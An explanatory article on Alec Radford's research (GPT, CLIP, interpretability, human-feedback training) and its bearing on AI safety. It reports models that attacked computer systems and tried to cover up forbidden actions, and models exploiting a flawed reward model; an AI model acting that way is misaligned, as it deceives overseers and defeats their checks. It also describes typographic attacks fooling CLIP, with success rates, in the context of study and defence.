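# Alec Radford's research on GPT, CLIP and the inside of neural networks, and what it means for AI safety

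## Radford's career, public statements and main models

Alec Radford (born April 1993) is an American artificial intelligence researcher. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, Radford was first author of the papers on the language models GPT (short for "generative pre-trained transformer") and GPT-2, the image-recognition model CLIP and the speech-recognition model Whisper. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that learns to continue a piece of text. Today's chatbots build on the method in the GPT and GPT-2 papers, which is to train one big network to predict raw text, then adapt it to tasks or just ask it to do them.

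AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm through accident, misuse or unintended behavior. Radford's work matters to it because his training method produces abilities that no one programmed. A network trained only to predict becomes able to answer questions or sort photographs, and its developers find out what it can do only after training it.

### Career

Radford grew up in the suburbs of Dallas and Fort Worth and entered Olin College, a small engineering school near Boston, in 2011. *THE PEOPLE ARE IN THE COMPUTER* (Bauman, 2025), a profile for the digital-art publication Le Random, gives the fullest account of these years. Radford and a classmate, Slater Victoroff, entered contests on Kaggle, a website where companies post data problems for prize money. Victoroff had dismissed neural networks, but Radford's results changed his mind. With two other students, Diana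 Yuan and Madison May, they founded indico, a start-up meant to make machine learning usable by ordinary software developers. In August 2014 the four left college for a start-up accelerator program, and by the end of the year indico had raised $3 million. Bauman writes that Radford holds a bachelor's degree from Olin, but other biographies say he never graduated.

At indico, Radford published coding tutorials on neural networks and spent much of 2015 getting the networks to generate images. The main result was DCGAN, which Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. As each network improves,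 the other's task gets harder, and the images get better. DCGAN was a set of design constraints that made this work with convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. The paper's broader aim was to learn from unlabeled images. Convolutional networks had done very well at learning from images that people had labeled, but learning from unlabeled ones had received much less attention. Radford later worked on the same problem with other kinds of data in GPT and CLIP.

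Radford joined OpenAI in 2016 and left in December 2024 to do independent research. Today's General Counsel's *OpenAI Researcher Subpoenaed in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) wrongly dates his departure to 2023, while RightsTech's *Key ex-OpenAI researcher subpoenaed in AI copyright case* correctly dates it to late 2024. Around March 2025, he became an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. His research since leaving OpenAI includes work on removing dangerous material from training data token by token, and talkie, a language model trained only on texts published before 1931.

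In the lawsuit, writers including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Michael Chabon allege that OpenAI infringed their copyrights by using their books to train its models without permission. OpenAI's defense is fair use. The court dismissed some of the claims but let the direct infringement claim proceed. Radford received a subpoena on February 25, 2025, according to Gülen (2025), in *Alec Radford leaves OpenAI and now he’s being pulled into a lawsuit*. Today's General Counsel reported that the writers' lawyers also wanted testimony from two other former OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, who had gone on to lead its rival Anthropic. On March 5, a magistrate judge ordered Amodei to answer questions in two copyright cases.

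### Public statements

Radford has said little in public, and hardly any of it concerns where AI is heading. Bauman collects posts from 2015 and remarks from an early interview about building a first computer at age five and the rigors of a Catholic high school. On October 1, 2015, Radford announced "text to image working (sort of) (still bad)", an early attempt at generating images from text, which DALL·E later made famous. According to a biography on the software site GitHub, Radford's job was to make machine learning accessible to developers, but the time actually went to making pretty pictures. Radford did not respond to Bauman's requests for comment.

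Ross Andersen's long Atlantic article, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023), reports the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, on human extinction, runaway AI and government oversight. It would have been a natural place for Radford to give an opinion on risk, but Andersen never quotes him, though he describes him as the researcher behind an important experiment. Radford's papers reveal even less about his views on risk. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the CLIP paper (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), mentions in a footnote that "Alec" learned more about flower species and German traffic signs than he had expected.

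No statement of Radford's position on AI risk has turned up, though posts on X, recorded talks or the interviews about talkie could contain one. The CLIP paper has a section on policy and ethics, but the paper has twelve authors, including members of OpenAI's policy staff, and doesn't show which opinions are Radford's. Other people's praise doesn't show Radford's views on risk either. Bauman calls Radford "the inventor of ChatGPT", but concedes that crediting deep learning's advances to one person is reductive. Radford led the research on which ChatGPT is based, and a much larger group built the product.

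### Next-token prediction and GPT-1

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training the network sees real text, so the correct next token is always known. The error, or loss, on one prediction is

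loss = −ln p(correct token)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Certainty in the right answer costs 0, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6.

Andersen's article uses the sentence "The day after Wednesday is …", which an untrained network might complete with "purple". Suppose the vocabulary has just four tokens.

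| Next token | Probability at first | After one adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| purple | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Friday | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Thursday (correct) | 0.10 | 0.27 |

At first the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each score, which shows which way to move that score. The slope is the token's probability minus one for the correct token, and the token's probability for every other token. Subtracting each slope from its score (−0.90 for "Thursday", 0.40 for "purple" and so on) gives the right-hand column, and the loss drops to 1.30. In a real network, the scores can't be adjusted directly. The training program instead works backward through the layers to find how each internal number, or parameter, contributed to the error, changes all of them slightly, and moves on to the next passage. The text already contains the correct tokens, so nobody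 has to label it.

Radford's first striking result with this kind of training came in 2017, from a network that predicted Amazon reviews one character at a time. Without being instructed to, the network developed a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Sutskever wondered whether more varied text would make a network represent much more of the world's structure and, Andersen reports, told Radford to think bigger than Amazon reviews. The network designs of early 2017 were too slow for that, but in June researchers at Google published the transformer, which processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel. Sutskever recalled that the reaction at OpenAI the next day was "That is the thing."

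GPT-1 followed a year later, with 117 million parameters. In Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, training has two stages. The first, pretraining, is next-token prediction on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books. The GPT paper (2018) writes the quantity to maximize as

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

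Here U is the whole text, uᵢ is its i-th token, k is the number of earlier tokens the network receives as input (512 in GPT-1), and Θ is the parameters. The formula is the loss from the toy example with the sign reversed, summed over every token in the books.

The second stage, fine-tuning, continued the training on labeled examples of one task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Radford and colleagues rewrote each task's input as a single run of tokens, for example by putting a special marker between the two sentences, so that the pretrained network needed almost no redesign. Fine-tuning gave good results from modest amounts of labeled data, but every new task required its own labeled data and its own retrained copy of the model.

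### GPT-2 and zero-shot use

A side experiment in the GPT-1 paper suggested a way around fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the pretrained network, the team used improvised methods to test it on four tasks. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Performance on these tests rose steadily as pretraining went on. Doing a task without training examples of it is called zero-shot use. In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues name this analysis as the basis for GPT-2.

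*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) focused entirely on zero-shot use. GPT-2 had the same objective as GPT-1 and a very similar design, but it was larger and trained on new data. Its training set, WebText, held over eight million web pages that had each received a minimum number of upvotes on Reddit, a crude way of letting people filter the web for quality.

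| | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Tokens visible at once | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

Radford led the first two of these and was one of many co-authors on the third.

To make GPT-2 answer questions about a document, the researchers gave it the document and the questions and let it continue the text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, it scored 55 on F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the task's roughly 127,000 training examples. The paper attributes this to the many natural demonstrations of tasks in web text, such as questions followed by answers, articles followed by summaries, and foreign phrases with translations. A network that predicts such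 text well has to learn something about each task.

GPT-2 did much better at some tasks than others. The largest version set records on seven of eight standard language-modeling datasets, which test the same skill it was trained on. Its translations and summaries were rudimentary compared with those of purpose-built systems. Still, Sutskever told Andersen that its ability to translate at all came as a surprise, since no one had trained it on paired sentences. Radford and colleagues also reported that GPT-2 "still underfits WebText", meaning that even the largest model had not learned everything it could from the data, so a bigger one would probably do better. These results also led OpenAI to release GPT-2 in stages, for fear of misuse.

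### CLIP

Computer vision researchers still normally trained models on images that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images. A network trained on it can recognize those 1,000 categories, and adding another requires more labeled images. CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, learns from captions instead. The team gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for half a million words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each.

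They first trained the network to predict captions word by word, as GPT does. This was inefficient because people can describe the same photograph in many ways. A simpler system that predicted a caption's words but not their order learned to recognize ImageNet's categories three times as fast. Replacing word prediction with matching captions to images made learning another four times as fast.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how nearly they point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities:

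| | "a dog on a beach" | "a crane in a marsh" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Photo of the crane | 0.12 | **0.25** | 0.08 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.06 | 0.09 | **0.28** |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training raises those three numbers and lowers the other six, using the same kind of loss as GPT. Along the first row, CLIP has to choose a caption for the dog photo. It multiplies the similarities by a scaling factor, here 10, and applies softmax, which gives the right caption a probability of 0.82 and hence a loss of 0.20. The other rows give 0.38 and 0.23. Reading down the columns, CLIP has to choose a photo for each caption, and the losses are 0.23, 0.35 and 0.21. The total loss is the average of the row losses and the column losses, about 0.27. For a batch of N pairs, with sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and text j and c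 for the scaling factor, the formula is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(c·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sᵢⱼ) ) + ln( exp(c·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼᵢ) ) ]

CLIP learns c along with its other parameters. Each training batch held 32,768 image-caption pairs, so CLIP compared each image with its true caption and 32,767 wrong ones. This left more than a billion mismatched pairs per batch to push apart. The best-performing version trained for 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

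Once trained, CLIP can classify images without further training. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. This zero-shot method was right 76.2% of the time on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard vision network trained on all 1.28 million labeled images. The previous zero-shot attempt, a 2017 system called Visual N-Grams, had reached 11.5%. Radford and colleagues caution that the improvement was not purely due to the method, since CLIP had ten times the data and probably over a thousand times the training compute. When they trained a small CLIP on the dataset used for Visual N-Grams, it matched the older system's score within a day on one processor.

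The wording of the labels affects CLIP's accuracy. ImageNet includes both the bird and the machine called a crane, and the class name alone doesn't distinguish them. Putting the label into "A photo of a …" added 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. The best ImageNet systems of the time, which were trained on labeled images, scored 88.4%. CLIP did poorly at counting objects, classifying satellite images, recognizing traffic signs and spotting tumors in tissue samples. For safety, CLIP's flexibility matters at least as much as its accuracy, because anyone who can write a caption can make a new classifier, including one that CLIP's developers never thought of or tested.

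### Scaling laws and the joint papers

CLIP's eight versions spanned almost a hundredfold range of compute, and their average performance on new datasets rose smoothly across it. OpenAI had already found the same regularity in language models. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and Sam McCandlish led *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), on which Radford was one of ten authors. They trained models of many sizes and found that, where data and training time are not the bottleneck, the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

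L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, and N excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Because the exponent is small, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and multiplying them by ten cuts it by about 16%. But the curve held over a huge range, so a laboratory could train a few small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Similar laws held for the amount of data and of compute.

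The paper also gave advice on how to spend a larger budget, and that part did not last. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model about five times as large and less than twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

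E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. The 2020 team had reached a different answer partly because it used the same schedule of step sizes for training runs of different lengths, which made short runs look worse than they had to. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's group built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Loss still followed a power law, but the very large models of 2020 and 2021 had been trained on too little text for their size.

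Radford also co-wrote, with others as lead authors, papers on Sparse Transformers (2019), which need less computation than standard transformers on long sequences; Image GPT (2020), which predicts pixels the way GPT predicts tokens; the music generator Jukebox (2020); the image generator DALL·E (2021); and embeddings for text and code (2022). The 2023 GPT-4 technical report lists Radford among its several hundred contributors.

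Scaling laws predict a model's average error over a large body of text, but not which abilities it will have, as GPT-2's translations had already suggested. With GPT-4, this uncertainty became a practical safety problem. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI and one of Radford's co-authors on CLIP, told Andersen that for all she and her colleagues knew, the finished model could have been "10 times more powerful" than the one before. OpenAI brought in about 50 outside testers, who spent months trying to find out what it would do.

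## What was found inside the networks

Outside testers, like the 50 or so who tried GPT-4, find only the behavior they think to look for. Interpretability researchers instead examine the numbers inside a network to learn what they represent and how the network computes with them. They hope to spot a dangerous ability or a hidden aim before it shows in a model's behavior. Radford co-wrote three well-known studies of this kind and was lead author of the first.

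### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever tested whether a network trained only to predict the next character would learn anything as abstract as an opinion. Their network had one layer of 4,096 units and was recurrent, meaning that it updated the units' values after reading each character. These values were its memory of the text so far, and it used them to predict the next character. The researchers trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews.

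To see what the memory held, the researchers fed in a passage, took the final values of its 4,096 numbers, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier was a weighted sum, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it was right 91.8% of the time, beating the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. With only a dozen labeled examples, it matched some older systems. This kind of penalty helps most when only a few inputs matter, so the researchers checked which units had large weights. One unit stood out, and when they plotted its final value for a large set of IMDB film reviews, the values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

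A cutoff on this unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised the accuracy only to 92.88%. Almost everything the network retained about sentiment was therefore in that one unit. The best system of the time, which was trained on both labeled and unlabeled text, scored 94.09%.

Accurate classification shows that the unit's value goes along with sentiment, but the unit could still have been a by-product that played no part in choosing the next character. To test this, the researchers had the network write new reviews with the unit held at 1 for every character, then at −1, and changed nothing else. At 1, the network wrote lines like "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it wrote complaints about a blank package and wasted money. Since the researchers had set the value themselves, the unit must have caused the change in tone.

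They controlled the text only loosely. Some of the reviews written at −1 contained praise, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The paper prints a few random samples and gives no count of how often the tone changed. Radford and colleagues also could not say for certain why the concept was stored in one unit. They suggested that sentiment is very useful for predicting the rest of a review, and that this type of network, which multiplies units one by one, may favor storing a concept in a single place. Sentiment in product reviews was probably an unusually easy case. Even on Yelp's reviews of businesses, where hospitality and location matter, accuracy leveled off after about ten labeled examples, and a method that counts common short phrases did slightly better.

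### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, turned out to contain many more such units. Gabriel Goh led the study of them, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). Radford was the first to notice that CLIP was learning to read, and he advised Goh every week.

The team used two main methods to study the last layers of CLIP's image network. In the first, they ran many photographs through the network and picked out those that activated a given neuron most. The second, feature visualization, generates an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts with a meaningless image, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's output, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. The team also showed the network pictures of written words.

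One neuron in CLIP responded to photos of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". In 2005 neuroscientists had reported a similar neuron in the human brain that responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. A face neuron in an older vision network, Inception v1, responded to photos of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. Other neurons in CLIP responded to emotions, regions of the world, seasons, brands or art styles. In a random sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues found that 76% had one understandable theme, 18% mixed several, and 6% made no sense to them.

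Looking only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can make the neuron seem simpler than it is, so the team also sampled images from across its whole range. They labeled about 650 images by hand for a neuron that responded to Donald Trump. At the highest activations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Associates such as Mike Pence appeared at lower activations, while photos of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced negative ones. The neuron seems to respond to association with Trump more than to his face.

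Some of the associations were offensive. One neuron responded to the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". When the team compared CLIP's internal numbers for images of written words, the closest match for "terrorist", among words that don't contain "terror", was "Muslims". An immigration neuron responded to Latin America. OpenAI's announcement of the study describes a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Proving that the model will treat people unfairly takes more than finding such a neuron. It requires testing the model's outputs, and the CLIP team ran some of those tests separately. But these neurons can point testers to biases they hadn't thought of, such as Goh and colleagues' example of a model that treats parents differently because there is a child's drawing in the background.

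The neurons also exposed a weakness, because if the same neuron fires for a thing and for its written name, later steps of the computation may not distinguish between the two. Radford proposed testing this as a way to attack the model. In the best-known result, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, as The Decoder reported. To measure how often such attacks work, the team printed a word or symbol eight times on each of 1,000 photographs, altering 7 to 8% of the pixels, and then used a classifier built on CLIP's features to identify the object.

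| Text added to the photo | Wrong answer sought | Success rate | How the team found the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | by inspecting neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | by trying out category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | by inspecting neurons |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | by inspecting neurons |

The last column matters most for interpretability. The team had seen that the neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and they used this to predict an error the model would make. The iPod attack in the automated tests came from a search through category names, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The iPod error also depends on which captions CLIP can choose from. Users soon found that better-worded captions greatly reduced it, so CLIP does detect an apple with a piece of paper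 on it.

### Sparse autoencoders

CLIP can often identify a photo as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighborhood, but OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They guessed that the information lay in a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. They had also found polysemantic neurons, which have several unrelated roles, such as one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

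The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but only a few of the concepts occur in any one passage. It can therefore give each concept its own direction and let the directions share neurons, at the price of some interference. Take a network with just two neurons and four concepts, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
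|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| a question | 0 | 1 |
| legal language | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a date | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Neuron 1's value rises for French text, legal language and dates, so it doesn't show which of them is present unless it is combined with the second neuron's value, which is usually enough to tell.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. It rewrites a model's activations as a few active items, or latents, from a large learned dictionary, and then rebuilds the activations from those items alone. Radford was one of nine authors of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Their encoder, decoder and loss are

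z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the list of activations, z the latents and x̂ the reconstruction of x. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_pre is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their reconstruction.

Suppose the two neurons' activations are x = (1.3, 1.5), the offset is zero and k is 1. In this example, the encoder scores each concept by multiplying its two entries in the table by the two activations and adding the results. French text gets 1.3, a question 1.5, legal language 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98, and a date 0.14. TopK keeps only legal language. The decoder multiplies that direction by 1.98, which gives x̂ = (1.19, 1.58), and the loss is about 0.02. If TopK had kept "a question" instead, the reconstruction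 would have been (0, 1.5) and the loss 1.69. Over billions of tokens, training adjusts the directions so that a few at a time are enough to reconstruct the activations well. After training, people work out what each latent stands for by reading the passages that activate it.

Earlier sparse autoencoders kept most latents at zero by penalizing their total size. The penalty also shrank the useful latents, and researchers had to tune its strength by trial and error. TopK lets them set the number of active latents directly. Many latents also stopped activating altogether during training, up to 90% of them in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. To prevent this, they set the encoder's initial weights to the transpose of the decoder's and trained the dead latents to predict the error left by the others. In their largest run, only 7% of latents were dead.

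That run trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. To test how much the autoencoder captured, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at that layer with its reconstruction of them. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The predictions were still good, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, but a tenfold cut in compute means a large drop in ability, and this one came from replacing a single layer. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with wiping out the layer's activations entirely. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because wiping out the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

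Larger dictionaries gave lower error along a predictable curve, much like the scaling laws for language models. But the curve seemed to level off above zero, possibly because some of the activity has no structure that a dictionary can capture. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues warn that an explanation can score well even when it is too broad. In earlier work, the explanation "stop" got a high score for a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", although the feature didn't fire on most uses of the word. They write that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, still didn't fit a single concept.

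### GPT-2 and CLIP as test subjects

Gao and colleagues tested much of their method on GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, before or alongside GPT-4. Researchers often use GPT-2 small for this work because OpenAI published its weights and it fits on an ordinary computer. The most detailed study of it is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced how it completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna".

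GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang's group found 26 that are mainly responsible for its performance on this task. Some detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "Tom", and a last set copies the remaining name to the output. Much as in the sentiment experiment, the researchers tested this account by changing the heads' outputs and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. When they switched off the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over part of the copying. Deleting the part of a model that seems responsible for a dangerous ability may therefore not remove that ability.

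CLIP is also convenient to study because it places images and texts in the same space, so researchers can use text to describe what its image network does. In 2023 Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt split CLIP's final representation of an image into the contributions of separate attention heads and patches of the image, then searched for the phrases that best matched each head's contributions. Some heads specialized in shape, others in color or location. The researchers used these findings to reduce a fault that was already known. On a test set where water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, CLIP tends to classify the birds by the background. Removing the heads that dealt with location made it more accurate on birds shown against the less usual background.

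### Doubts about the method

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders could do this for any concept in any model. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They compared classifiers built on latents with ordinary probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, like the one Radford used in 2017. They used 113 datasets and conditions that should have favored the latents, such as few training examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The latent-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

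A probe needs labeled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, and the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is that it might contain concepts nobody has thought of. The 2025 result doesn't rule out that use, but it is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect known dangers, which is the more immediate need. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it could measure progress, a change that Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Sparse autoencoders still have more modest uses, and Radford later used them to help label training data.

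Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the CLIP neurons with Radford and is now at the start-up Goodfire, raised a different objection in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was a misreading and that researchers can study neurons directly, without a dictionary. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in Inception v1, responds to both cats and cars. In 2021 Goh, Cammarata and their colleagues concluded that it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He argues that other mixtures grow like branches, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

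In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weights language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%. The two efforts used different models and tools, and Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes other evidence from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. That suggests that few neurons matter at any one moment, but it doesn't show that people can understand what those few are doing. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a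 hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The cat-and-car neuron gives the skeptics some support, since some of the same people studied it twice and came to opposite conclusions.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also scaled back its goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms in full, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favors work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons for the change also make it more urgent to look inside models. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Models have also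 attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

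## Experiments that change how a model is trained

Anthropic's monitors check a model after it has acquired its abilities and habits in training. Developers can also step in earlier, by changing what the training rewards or which text it includes. Radford co-authored early work on rewards at OpenAI, and since leaving he has worked on which text to include.

### Human feedback

People can say which of several summaries they like best, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used such choices to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Radford was one of the paper's eight authors.

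Hired labelers read four continuations of the same text and picked the best. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a copy of GPT-2 altered to output a single score for a text. The reward model is trained with the same kind of loss as GPT, but the correct answer is the labeler's pick among the four continuations instead of the next token. The team then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train GPT-2 itself to write text that the reward model scores highly. In PPO, the model writes many texts, and the algorithm then raises the probability of word choices that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), by John Schulman, Radford and three co-authors, introduced PPO, which is designed to remove the incentive for changing any of these probabilities by more than a set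 ratio in one update.

A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the labelers saw, so Ziegler's team also penalized the model for drifting away from the original GPT-2. The full reward for writing y in response to x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to y, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a summary scores 2 and β is 0.1. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to write that summary, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, and the reward is 1.7. If it is a million times as likely, the penalty is 1.4 and the reward falls to 0.6. When the team left the penalty out, the model wrote high-scoring gibberish such as "easily easily easily!"

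With 5,000 human choices, the method worked well for style. Labelers who wanted cheerful continuations preferred the new model's to the original's 88% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the model had mostly learned to copy from the text, copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labelers in a hurry can check them quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

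A coding mistake caused a worse failure by flipping the sign of the reward, so that training favored the text people liked least. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota production line.

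Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised the labelers more closely and used larger models in a follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Radford was one of its nine authors. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

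Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could push this kind of training by using an early reward model to train a series of models with different drift penalties, then asking people to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually people tended to like a summary less the higher it scored. The reward model had learned from a limited set of comparisons, and heavy training led the models to write text that it scored wrongly. The same thing happened sooner with ROUGE, an older automatic score based on overlapping words. OpenAI later used human feedback to train ChatGPT, so this weakness matters beyond summaries.

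### Codex

Models can also fall short of what people want without any reward model to exploit. Radford was one of 58 authors of Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, a GPT model with up to 12 billion parameters that OpenAI fine-tuned on public Python code. To test it, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. Each has a description of what a function should do and automatic tests of whether it does it. The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If c of n attempts pass, then

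pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 working programs in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% in a hundred, while GPT-3 solved none.

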